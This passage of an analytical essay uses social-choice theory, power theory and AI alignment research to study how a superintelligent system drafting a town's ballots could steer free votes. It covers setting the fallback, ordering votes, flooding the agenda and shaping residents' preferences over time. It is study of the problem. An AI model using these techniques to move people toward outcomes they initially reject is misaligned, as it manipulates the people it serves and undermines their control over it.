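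### What is the system protecting?

US Steel would have had to pay for cleaner air. The system may have no money, comfort or position to lose if the share goes back to 40, so it may have no interests for a nondecision to protect. But the 1970 definition mentions values as well as interests. In a footnote to their 1963 paper, Bachrach and Baratz adopted a definition on which valuing something means acting to bring it about. By that definition, the system values 60 if it writes ballots to get the town to 60 and keep it there, whether or not it feels anything or has anything at stake.

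Now suppose the system does not care whether the share is 40 or 60. It drafts ballots only when something new needs settling, and it treats the share as settled. Leaving the question off then protects none of the system's own values or interests, so it is not a nondecision in the 1970 sense. It is still bias, because residents who prefer 60 get their way every year without campaigning. Debnam noticed this gap in the 1970 definition, which leaves out bias that runs against the decision-maker's own values. The 1963 definition covers such cases but does not settle who is exercising power.

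The residents who like 60 did not write the drafting rule and cannot change it, so the power is hard to attribute to them. The system can change the rule, and it could hardly plead ignorance of the effects. In 1974 Lukes argued that an agent can exercise power without knowing the consequences of its actions, as long as it could have found them out. A company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists never checked whether the drug was safe, whereas cigarette makers did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A superintelligence that writes every ballot could easily work out what its drafting rule leaves off, and keeping the rule after doing so would be a decision.

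### Does anyone have to mind?

The 1970 book also required a grievance, open or hidden, that an observer could find. Finding one looks easy in the town, since an investigator who asked residents about the share would learn that most want 40. But Wolfinger noted that the book said direct questioning was unlikely to reveal much, because people may be unaware of what has happened, want to conceal it, or be preoccupied with defeat. He added that the book barely used its authors' survey of Baltimore residents.

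It is also unclear how strong a grievance must be. Lukes asked in 1974 whether "grievance" meant an articulated demand, an undirected complaint or a vague feeling of unease. A preference for 40 that people mention only when an investigator asks is weaker than most complaints. If only firm demands count, the town may have no grievances, and the system would be partly responsible, because people who never see a proposal or hear that their neighbours would support it have little reason to turn a preference into a demand. Crenson similarly wrote that limits on what a city decides can deny minorities "the opportunity to grow to majorities".

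Eventually, the town's residents will never have known a share below 60 and will say they want 60. Under the 1970 rule, no nondecision is possible at that point. Bachrach and Baratz thought that only a philosopher might be able to tell whether such a consensus was genuine. In 1975 they went further, citing Crenson and Lukes, and conceded that their idea of interests was probably too narrow for places where nobody seems to dissent. The third dimension addresses whether the system's power could have produced the contentment. But even under the 1970 rule, later contentment does not cancel the years when most residents wanted 40 and had no chance to vote for it.

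### Asking about everything

The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* notes that an issue may be missing from the agenda because it threatens somebody or because it competes with others for limited space, so not every omission is suspicious. A superintelligence could draft any number of ballots, so one remedy might be to make it ask the residents about everything.

Lukes's 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar gives a reason to doubt that this would work. He observes that debate about the second dimension has concentrated on how the powerful sideline inconvenient issues. The second Trump administration did nearly the opposite, setting the agenda with a mass of orders and announcements in its first days. It followed the advice of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to "flood the zone". Lukes proposes calling this "demobilization through chaos" and argues that it depends less on the content of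 the flood than on continual distraction. He illustrates this argument rather than testing it, but Crenson's finding that issues crowd one another out gives it some support.

In the town, the system might put 400 questions to the residents in a year. The return to 40 might be number 212, between two questions on drainage. Nothing is missing from the agenda, and any resident may vote on any of it. But few will have read that far, and those who have may not know that their neighbours care about the same question. This could happen without the system intending it, since a system that sincerely wanted to consult people about everything would produce the same ballots. The town could limit the number of questions and require a new vote on the share every few years. Then somebody would have to choose the other questions, and if the residents left that to the system, it would control most of the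 agenda again.

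## How far can the author of the options steer a free vote?

Agenda control is the ability to decide which options people choose among, the order in which they consider them, and the fallback, which is what happens if they refuse the option on offer. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly how much this ability can change the outcome.

The simplest case has one chooser. Suppose a resident ranks ten possible uses for an empty building. The system shows her three of them, and she honestly picks the one she likes best. The system can get her to pick her fifth choice by showing it with her eighth and ninth. The same method works for any option down to her eighth choice, which she will pick if the alternatives are her ninth and tenth. It fails only for her two worst options, because any menu of three that contains one of them also contains something she likes better.

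If the system drew one of the 120 possible menus at random, she would get one of her top three choices about 71 per cent of the time. Only one menu leads to her eighth choice, so chance would be a poor explanation if she kept getting it.

She has to pick one of the three, though. If she could instead turn them all down and leave the building empty, the system could lead her only to uses she prefers to an empty building. How far it could steer her would then depend on how much she dislikes leaving the building empty.

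### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works this out for a whole electorate. In its model a "setter", such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. Voters either accept it or get the fallback, and nobody else may propose anything. The setter knows what every voter wants and looks for the largest budget that will pass. Romer and Rosenthal allowed that the setter may sincerely believe the spending is good for the community. This doesn't change the result, so the model also fits a system that means well.

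In the town, the fallback is the present share of 20 and the median resident wants 40. Assume that each resident votes for whichever share is closer to the one she wants and, as in the model, for the proposal if the two are equally close. A proposal of 60 is as far above 40 as the fallback is below it, so the median resident votes yes, as does everyone who wants more than she does. That makes at least 452 votes out of 903. At 61, she and everyone who wants less vote no. The highest share that can pass is therefore twice the median minus the fallback.

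| Fallback | Highest share that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 35 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 |

With the fallback at 20, the system can get the 60 it thinks best in a free vote, without deceiving anyone. Romer and Rosenthal show that when the fallback is already at or above the median, a setter who wants more can do no better than keep the fallback. Once the town's share reaches 60, the system has no reason to hold another ballot.

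If residents could amend the proposal freely, 40 would win. Somebody could propose 50 instead of 60, and it would pass because it is closer to what the median resident wants. Somebody else could then propose 45. The process would stop at 40, since residents who want 40 or less would defeat anything higher and those who want 40 or more would defeat anything lower. The result is 60 rather than 40 only because the system alone can write proposals.

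The formula does not hold in every case. If a point too many bothers residents twice as much as a point too few, the limit falls from 60 to 50. Romer and Rosenthal give an example with three voters and a new bridge in which the deciding voter changes with the quality of the old bridge, and is often not the median voter. Residents may also reject a change that brings them only a trivial gain. If the median resident will vote only for a share at least five points closer to her preferred share than the current one, the limit is 55.

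### Who sets the fallback?

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law usually fixes the fallback and that the setter cannot change it. They also observed that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the setter gains from making the only proposal. A setter who could also choose the fallback could steer the outcome much further.

The system maintains the machines, so it may have that choice. Suppose it introduces a rule that all the machines stop at the end of the year unless the residents renew them. The fallback is then 0, and anything up to 80 will pass. The system doesn't need to threaten anybody, because the briefing can just report the rule. The rule even looks like a safeguard, since no machine runs without the residents' consent.

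Romer and Rosenthal noticed the same paradox in public finance. Voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because if every tax needs a vote, a "no" leaves them with no services. They had a similar worry about "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their budgets from nothing every few years. They thought the reform might strengthen an agency if a majority would not accept the end of its programme.

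They proposed testing the model in Oregon, where school districts had to ask voters each year for any spending above a statutory amount. This fallback depended on each district's finances in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to current needs, and in many districts it was zero. Districts with a low fallback should spend more if officials were exploiting it, but the fallback should make no difference if proposals faced real competition.

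Oregon later changed the rule. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters refused a levy could still spend at least as much as the year before, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. This finding is more persuasive than a comparison between districts, which may differ in many ways, because the fallback changed within the same districts. The change is also the closest real counterpart to moving the town's fallback from 0 to 20.

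In New York State, where about 750 school budgets go to a vote every year, officials may submit a revised budget after a defeat (Evdokimov 2022). A second vote helps residents only if rejecting the first proposal changes the next one. A system that knows a budget of 60 will pass in the final vote can propose 60 both times. If it is unsure what will pass, a defeat is evidence that the median resident wants less than it thought, and it may then propose 50.

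### The order of the votes

The shares of work lie on a single scale, and 40 beats every other point on it. Other questions have no such winner. Suppose the machines save the town money, which it can spend on lower taxes (A), a clinic (B) or a library (C). The town's three districts have 301 voters each.

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | B | C |
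| South | B | C | A |
| East | C | A | B |

A majority of 602 to 301 prefers A to B, and majorities of the same size prefer B to C and C to A. The residents' collective preferences form a cycle, although each resident's ranking is consistent. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the system can make any of them win.

| Opening vote | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
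| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |

Every option is on the ballot and every resident votes honestly, so there is no nondecision here. The order of the votes still determines the result, because whichever option enters last wins.

Richard McKelvey proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered votes on two or more dimensions at once, such as the machines' share and the tax rate. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers whatever is closer to it. The result assumes that the setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters sincerely support the option they prefer in each vote. It also requires that no combination can beat or tie all the others, which is almost always true in two or more dimensions. Under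 these conditions, the setter can get from any starting point to any other, however extreme, through a sequence of majority votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to far more general preferences. He noted that the votes could end at a point that is worse for everyone than some alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, accepted McKelvey's theorem but asked how many votes a setter would need to move the outcome. Their answer uses the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points evenly. Its radius measures how far the electorate is from having an option that nothing can beat. Each vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the radius. If the radius is 2 points and the town starts at the centre,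 moving it 40 points out takes at least ten votes, with proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other. Requiring each proposal to stay close to the current position makes it even harder to move outward. Feld and his colleagues expected the yolk to be small in most electorates, so a setter could probably do less to 903 residents in practice than the theorem suggests. Moving the outcome towards the centre takes at most two votes.

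Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a decision at their large flying club, which had to choose its fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to choose among these by majority vote in a single meeting. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that one can sometimes control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda", though they did not know how wide a range of cases this covered.

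In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) reported experiments with committees whose members had fairly fixed preferences. They compared predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The most successful prediction was that committees would settle on the option that no majority would vote to replace. Controlling the agenda therefore doesn't always determine the outcome, because groups often find such an option if it exists and they can reach it.

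A longer list of options gives voters little protection. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (2026) examines a setter who splits the candidates into two groups for the opening round. More candidates make the manipulation easier, because votes scatter among the opponents of the setter's favourite. The paper uses extreme, cyclical preferences to find the upper limit of manipulation, so it does not estimate the effect in real elections.

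### Voters who look ahead

The residents can look ahead to later votes when deciding how to vote. Suppose they know that B will face C and the winner will face A. The south district likes B best and A least, but it can see that B would lose to A. It therefore votes for C, which goes on to beat A, and the system's plan to get A fails.

But the system can plan for this. If it announces that A will face C first and the winner will face B, residents can see that C would lose to B. The first vote is then effectively between A and B, so the east district votes for A even though it likes C better, and the system still gets A by using a different order.

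In larger problems, voters' foresight restricts a setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that such a setter cannot reach any option that the present arrangement "covers". The present arrangement covers an option if it beats that option and everything that beats the present arrangement also beats that option.

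*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if the setter can instead choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. One of its examples has four options and fits the three districts if Z is the present arrangement.

| District | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Z | W | X | Y |
| South | X | Y | Z | W |
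| East | Y | Z | W | X |

The system likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. Every resident prefers Z to W. With three votes left before a deadline, the system can still get W, even if all the residents know what it wants and look ahead. It proposes replacing Z with Y, then Y with X, then X with W, and the north and east districts pass all three proposals.

The east district has reason to vote for W in the opening vote even though it prefers Z. If Z survives that vote, the system can use its two remaining proposals to reach X, which the east district likes least. The north district also prefers W to X. The residents cannot save Z by agreeing to refuse every proposal, because in the final vote the system would offer Y against Z, and the south and east districts would both have reason to accept Y.

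Ali and his colleagues proved that, given enough rounds of voting, the setter always gets her favourite outcome if and only if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition does not hold when the machines' share is the only issue. A system that wanted a share of 80 could raise it from 20 to 60, but no majority would then vote to raise it further, however many rounds the system held.

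The system could get round this by combining questions. In the standard models, almost any problem with three or more dimensions passes the test, so the setter may gain by adding matters that seemed settled. Payments to individuals are more effective. If each proposal could combine a share with a different payment or charge for every resident, three votes would be enough under simple majority rule, because the system could always favour some majority at the expense of the rest. The method fails if any resident has a veto. It also depends on a deadline, since in other models unlimited chances to reconsider severely constrain the setter.

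A setter who stays in place has a further advantage. *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015) models legislators who support a proposal that does nothing for them in order to keep their chance of a share in the next one. A large majority may therefore approve a policy that benefits few or none of its members. The system, which drafts the town's proposals every year, could make promises of this kind. Dahm and Glazer found that entitlements reduce the setter's power by limiting its discretion.

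In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy gave the chairs of laboratory committees control over the order of votes. Chairs used this control to their own advantage, and the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs also returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

### When one option beats all the others

The residents' best natural protection is an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, but whether it wins can depend on the voting procedure and the order of the options. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) compares two common procedures. Amendment voting puts options against each other in pairs, and such an option always wins if people vote sincerely. Successive voting takes the options one at a time and asks whether to accept each or go on to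 the rest. Under this procedure, the same option can lose unless it comes last.

Suppose 301 of the town's residents want 15, 301 want 40 and 301 want 60. In a straight vote, 40 beats either alternative by 602 to 301. But if the system first asks whether to settle on 40, the other two groups may both refuse, hoping for something better. The choice is then between 15 and 60, and 60 wins because those who want 40 prefer it as the closer option. With foresight, the residents who want 15 would accept 40 at once, since they prefer it to 60.

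Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, found a drawback even where the protection works. They modelled a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns from the results. The committee's decisions are unaffected by the choice of agenda only if there is always an option that beats all others. But under that condition, an interest group that pushes its favourite policy through once never reduces, and may increase, the number of times the committee adopts it. If learning could change the votes in less predictable ways, the push might backfire. A machine supplier that pays for a trial might therefore still influence a town whose decisions can't be changed by the design of the ballot.

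### Language models that write the ballot

Few experiments have put an AI in the setter's position. Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had language models play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One chose the only proposal, all three voted, and each group received a fallback payoff if the proposal failed.

In games where three groups had conflicting interests, the model GPT-4.1 got 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule. Each of the 15 left at least one group worse off than the fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two of 24 proposals passed, and both benefited every group. The votes were free in both versions, but majority rule let the proposer win with a deal that helped two groups and harmed the third.

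In another set of 60 games, this time with a Qwen model and a requirement of unanimity, the representative at risk of a loss always asked for a plan that would benefit all three, but the proposer usually offered something else. In one game, the fallback gave the proposer 41 points and the others 42 each. The representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, and the proposer offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The representative who stood to get 33 refused, so everybody received the fallback, and someone who saw only the vote would have blamed that representative despite the compromise they had suggested.

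The proposer had also harmed itself, since a different compromise would have given it 57 and still left the others better off. Both models were poor agenda setters and well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do in the same position.

People have also used AI to write options for human groups. The Habermas Machine drafts statements on a disputed question from participants' opinions, and the participants then judge the drafts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine was better than human mediators at helping people find common ground. Participants approved of the statements more after they had criticised a draft and the machine had revised it, although the revisions tended to overweight minority views. Unlike Ali's proposers, the machine was meant to find agreement, and participants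 took some part in the drafting through their criticism.

### What would a better predictor change?

All the strongest results assume that the setter knows what voters want. Real setters have to guess, which considerably limits how far they can move the outcome. If the system knows only that the median lies between 35 and 45, the highest proposal certain to pass against a fallback of 20 is 50. If it knows that the median is exactly 40, it can propose 60. The highest safe proposal falls by two points for each point that the median might lie below 40.

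Turnout is also uncertain, and *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) treats that uncertainty as part of the setter's problem. The system picks the polling day, so if it could foresee a day on which the median among those who vote would be 45, it could pass anything up to 70.

Some evidence suggests that AI can anticipate group decisions. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI agent on proposals in online organisations that members govern by voting. The agent's simulated votes matched the final result on 92.5 per cent of proposals, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter. If most proposals in these organisations pass, however, a program that always voted yes would also do well. A setter needs to know how people would vote on proposals that nobody has written yet, which is harder.

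In one of Fuad Ali's experiments, some proposers saw how many groups would gain from each plan and were told to assume that groups vote accordingly. They were 31.9 percentage points more likely than other proposers to choose the plan that was best for themselves among those that could pass. In the Qwen games, where every group had a veto, showing the proposer these counts raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60. Better prediction therefore helped the proposer, but whether it helped the others depended on whether they could refuse.

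The system's ability to predict residents would also weaken the protection they get from looking ahead. Residents need to know one another's preferences to see where a series of votes is going, and in the town they learn these largely through the system. If the system can predict residents but they cannot predict one another, they are closer to McKelvey's voters, who decide each vote without considering later ones. A superintelligence could also plan the long sequences of votes that Feld and his colleagues thought impractical, though residents would still have to turn up for every vote and might notice how sharply the proposals changed from one to the next.

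The other limits would apply even if the system could predict residents perfectly. It would know that residents would amend 60 down to 40, but it could not stop them if they had the right to amend. It would know who was going to use a veto, but it would still have to satisfy that person. Once 40 was on the ballot and the town voted on the options two at a time, no order of voting would defeat 40 unless residents misjudged their own interests. With the fallback at 20, a system that knew the residents perfectly could get 60 at most. To reach 61, it would have to worsen the fallback, add other questions to the ballot, or change what the residents want.

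## When does setting options become shaping what people want?

With the fallback at 20 and the median resident wanting 40, the system can get residents to approve at most 60. That limit holds only while the median stays at 40. Lukes argued in 1974 that power can also shape what people want, and he arrived at this third dimension of power through three criticisms of Bachrach and Baratz.

Lukes complained that Bachrach and Baratz treated every exclusion of an issue as someone's decision. He argued that the bias of a political system also rests on group habits and institutional practices, which can keep an issue out without anyone choosing to. This complaint has less force in the town than in most places, because a single system writes every ballot. But nobody decided that the residents would leave the drafting to the system, and that habit is part of the bias too.

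Lukes also objected that they looked for power only where someone could observe a conflict. Two methods on their own list, authority and manipulation, can work on people who have no quarrel with anyone. He then asked whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to get others to have the desires one wants them to have. Control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can do this without brainwashing. Lukes found examples in Dahl's own book on New Haven, where Dahl says that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them.

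Lukes's remaining complaint was that they presumed people without a grievance genuinely agree, which rules out by definition any consensus produced by power. He thought power could prevent grievances by leading people to accept their place, whether because they see no alternative to it, think it natural and unchangeable, or value it as beneficial or ordained by God.

In such a case, the conflict is latent and may never surface. Lukes held that claims about latent conflicts can be tested, but this part of his argument shows only that people can be content while others hold power over them. It gives no reason to think that anyone has shaped what the people of a particular contented town want.

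### What a menu can do without persuasion

Suppose the system stops writing briefings and writes only ballots. It no longer gives the residents any reason to like 60, so if they come to accept it, the cause must be the ballots or life under the result.

A ballot can keep people from seeing an alternative without changing what they want. If every vote for fifteen years is between 55 and 65, someone who moves to the town may never think of 40, though she might choose it at once if a neighbour mentioned it.

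Making the share seem natural takes longer and requires the options to stay much the same. People who grew up with 60 may take it for granted, as they do the width of the streets. In the chapters he added in 2005, Lukes credits the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu with showing in detail how conventions come to look like facts of nature without anyone intending it. He is less convinced by Bourdieu's explanation, that society "inscribes" its structure in people's bodies, and asks whether this is more than a suggestive metaphor.

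It is hardest to see how a ballot that doesn't praise 60 could make people value that result, but they can come to value it by choosing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research finding that people tend to think better of an option once they have picked it, and worse of the one they turned down, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. A resident who hesitantly picked 60 over 20 may therefore like 60 better afterwards. Lukes also cites Nietzsche's story of slaves who came to call their impotence goodness and their lowliness humility. The story is a polemic and proves little about real slaves, but it describes people who come to value their position without their masters having to argue for it.

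### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls wants that people have adjusted to their possibilities "adaptive preferences". The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the measure of justice if the available options have already shaped those wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox denies him nothing he wants, but he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them. His opinion therefore cannot justify keeping them from him.

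Lukes reports that Elster distinguishes adaptation, which in his sense happens without a person's awareness, from learning through experience and from the deliberate training of one's own desires that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The distinction matters in the town because residents who come to like 60 may have learned from experience that the machines do good work.

*Women and Human Development* (Nussbaum, 2000) describes adaptation in much harsher conditions. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India, earned less than the men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think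 of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor, but they were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

Lukes takes another example from the economist Amartya Sen. A survey in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, asked widows and widowers about their health. Although the women were more deprived, only 2.5 per cent of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the men.

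Poverty, custom and the power of men limited these women's lives, though no one had drawn up a list of options for them. Their cases show that people can feel no grievance while lacking things they would value, and that they may complain more when their situation improves. The cases do not show that every satisfied person has adapted to deprivation.

### How the town comes to want 60

Suppose the share has just risen to 60, and each year every resident's preferred share moves a quarter of the way towards it. The rate is invented. The median preferred share starts at 40 and changes as follows.

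| Years at 60 | Median resident wants | Winner of a vote between 40 and 60 | Winner if anyone may propose any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 49 | 40 | 49 |
| 3 | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 10 | 59 | 60 | 59 |

The system has to keep the choice between 40 and 60 off the ballot for only three years. After ten years, it can give up control of the agenda and let residents propose whatever they like, and they will vote to keep almost exactly what they have. An investigator who arrived then would find no grievances and no vote that residents wanted but were denied. Under Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 rule, she would have to presume that the consensus was genuine.

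If the town had moved to 40 at the start, the median would have stayed at 40 and the residents would have been content with that. So their contentment at 60 is no evidence that 60 suits them better, which is Elster's point about the fox.

The residents lived with 20 and still wanted 40, which challenges the assumption about drift. Wants evidently do not always settle on what people have. Perhaps the residents had seen machines at work in another town, or the share had only recently reached 20. Bad experience with the machines could also push the median down. The table shows what follows if people adapt, but whether they do is an empirical question.

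Drift alone cannot take the share above 60, because the median approaches 60 from below and a majority will prefer the present share to anything higher. The share can rise past 60 if the law requires a vote every year and sets 20 as the fallback when residents refuse the proposal. The system can then win approval for a share as high as twice the median minus 20, and each approved proposal moves the median further.

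| Vote | Median resident wants | Highest share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 |
| A year later | 45 | 70 |
| After two years | 51 | 82 |
| After three years | 59 | 98 |
| After four years | 69 | 100 |

A system with the goal of having machines do everything could get there in five free votes, even though residents would have rejected anything above 60 at the first. Each proposal settles this year's share and prepares the residents for next year's. Although every ballot is ordinary, a system that can foresee this drift and chooses its proposals accordingly is shaping what people want.

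In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa studied miners in an Appalachian valley and asked why they so often put up with severe inequality. He argued that the three dimensions of power reinforced one another. People who keep losing open fights stop raising demands, and after long enough they may come to see their situation as unchangeable, which makes the next challenge less likely and easier to defeat. The town's residents also stop raising demands, but through a gentler process. They have never lost a fight with the system, and each vote gave the majority something it preferred to the fallback.

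### Can anyone produce contentment on purpose?

Elster thought that adaptive preferences were real but doubted that power could produce them. He quoted the 1974 passage about shaping desires and considered two things Lukes might have meant. The first was that rulers deliberately instil the desires. Elster found this implausible because he believed that such states of mind are "essentially by-products", meaning that trying to bring them about is self-defeating. The second was only that the subjects' resignation is useful to rulers. That usefulness doesn't explain the resignation unless one can identify a feedback mechanism through which the benefit to rulers keeps it going.

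Lukes replied in 2005 that resignation may result from manipulation, though claiming that it does requires evidence. He cited John Stuart Mill, who argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that Victorian men wanted women to be willing slaves rather than forced ones, and used the whole of women's education to make them so. Lukes added that power can influence desires without anybody intending it, and that feedback mechanisms may well exist.

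Elster's claim about by-products is most convincing when people try to change themselves. Someone with insomnia can't fall asleep by trying, but somebody else can help by drawing the curtains. Similarly, a gardener can train the vine out of the fox's reach and wait for him to decide the grapes are sour. In the town, the system only has to hold the share at 60 for long enough, without trying to make anyone content. If it tried to talk the residents into contentment, they might well become suspicious, as Elster would expect. His account of adaptation therefore makes this kind of power easier to understand, because people adjust their own wants to the limits someone else sets.

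### Do people only pretend to agree?

The political scientist James Scott objected that the contentment is mostly an act. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which Lukes discusses at length, Scott drew on studies of slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons to show that subordinate people flatter their masters in public and criticise them among themselves, in what he called a "hidden transcript". They also express dissent in disguise, through jokes, rumours and folktales.

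Scott distinguished two theories of false consciousness. In the "thick" theory, people believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the "thin" theory, they only think it is inevitable. He rejected both for the societies he studied. Slaves and peasants could imagine a world without masters, or one with the roles reversed. They also rebelled fairly often and nearly always failed, so if they misjudged their chances, they overestimated them.

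Lukes accepts much of Scott's evidence but not his conclusion. Scott's rule is to read compliance as tactical, but he admits that the public record alone cannot show how much of it is sincere, so the rule assumes what it is supposed to establish. People may also dissent about some things and sincerely accept others. Scott's evidence comes mainly from places where coercion was open and brutal, where we would least expect willing consent.

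Scott's reasoning supports this last point. He suggests that people who are coerced are unlikely to become willing, because the threat is reason enough to obey. The system threatens nobody, so a resident who has voted for 60 cannot tell herself that she was forced to, and she has more need to find something good about it.

Scott also allowed that people may come to accept their subordination if they have no social space where they can talk freely. The system runs the channels through which the residents hear from one another, but they can still talk in their kitchens. If they complain about 60 there and praise it in public, Scott is right that they are pretending. A secret ballot on which anyone may propose any share would help to test this, provided the residents trusted its secrecy. People who were pretending would have no reason to continue in the booth, so a vote for 59 would be strong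 evidence against his explanation.

### Rewarding a system for satisfied users

Machine learning has a version of the same problem. Engineers often train a system to satisfy people's preferences, and if the system can also change those preferences, it can score well by making them easier to satisfy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this by simulating a recommender, a program that selects content for people to choose from. At each step the recommender shows a list, the user picks an item, and the user's preferences shift. The recommender never argues with users or refuses them an item from the list, so it resembles the system in the town. One version maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-run engagement.

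| Average total score | Immediate version | Long-run version | Long-run version with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the preferences users had at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the preferences users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-run version engaged users most, but judged by their original preferences, it did slightly worse than nothing. It had shifted their preferences in ways that made their choices more predictable. The penalty in the last column discouraged shifts away from the users' original preferences and from those they would have developed with a random recommender. It reduced engagement somewhat but prevented most of the damage.

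The simulated users adapt because Carroll and his colleagues programmed them to move towards preferences that were convenient given what they expected to see. The team also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The result therefore shows that ordinary training can find and exploit adaptation where it exists, even if the program controls only the list, but it doesn't show how far real people adapt. Training is also the kind of feedback mechanism that Elster asked for. It reinforces whatever raises the score, so if contented users raise the score, training will favour behaviour that makes them contented, even if no one intends this.

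### Which wants should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision-maker, an action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. Their model has a separate reward function for each state of mind a person might be in, and an action can change both the world and the person's state of mind. Judging which course of action is best therefore requires first choosing which state of mind's reward function to use.

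In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would hate this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further conspiracy theories at +100. If we score each step by Bob's opinion at the time, influencing him gives a higher total score from the third step on. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so any rule for choosing a policy has to favour one of them.

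The town example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the system maximises the ratings that residents give its services each year. Residents rate the services 80 at a share of 40 and 90 at a share of 60, provided that is the share they want. Otherwise, the rating falls by one for each point of difference between the actual share and the share the median resident wants. Keeping the share at 40 gives a rating of 80 every year. Moving it to 60 gives only 70 in the first year, but the rating rises as residents adapt.

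If each year is scored by what the residents want that year, a system gains from moving to 60 if it plans at least seven years ahead. If the whole period is scored by what they want at the end, a system that plans only three years ahead gains from the move. If it is scored by what they wanted at the start, no system gains, because 60 is then worth 70 points every year.

The original wants should not always decide, because they can be a reason to change someone as well as a reason not to. Suppose the residents had started out wanting 60 because they had never known anything else. A system that served that wish would resist any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An AI serving this ambition would push him into a life he then hates and keep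 him there.

The 2024 paper compares eight rules and finds a fault in each.

| Rule | Whose wants count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for creating wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those wants in |
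| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
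| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. In the town, this could rule out even the move from 20 to 40 that most residents want, because residents left at 20 might have come to prefer 20.

Lukes's real interests are one candidate for the privileged set, but they raise the same question of who picks them. The rules based on what people would have wanted without the system have a different weakness, because someone has to define "without the system." The 2022 study used a recommender that showed random lists as its baseline. A town could likewise draw its ballots by lot, but people would then adapt to whatever the lottery gave them.

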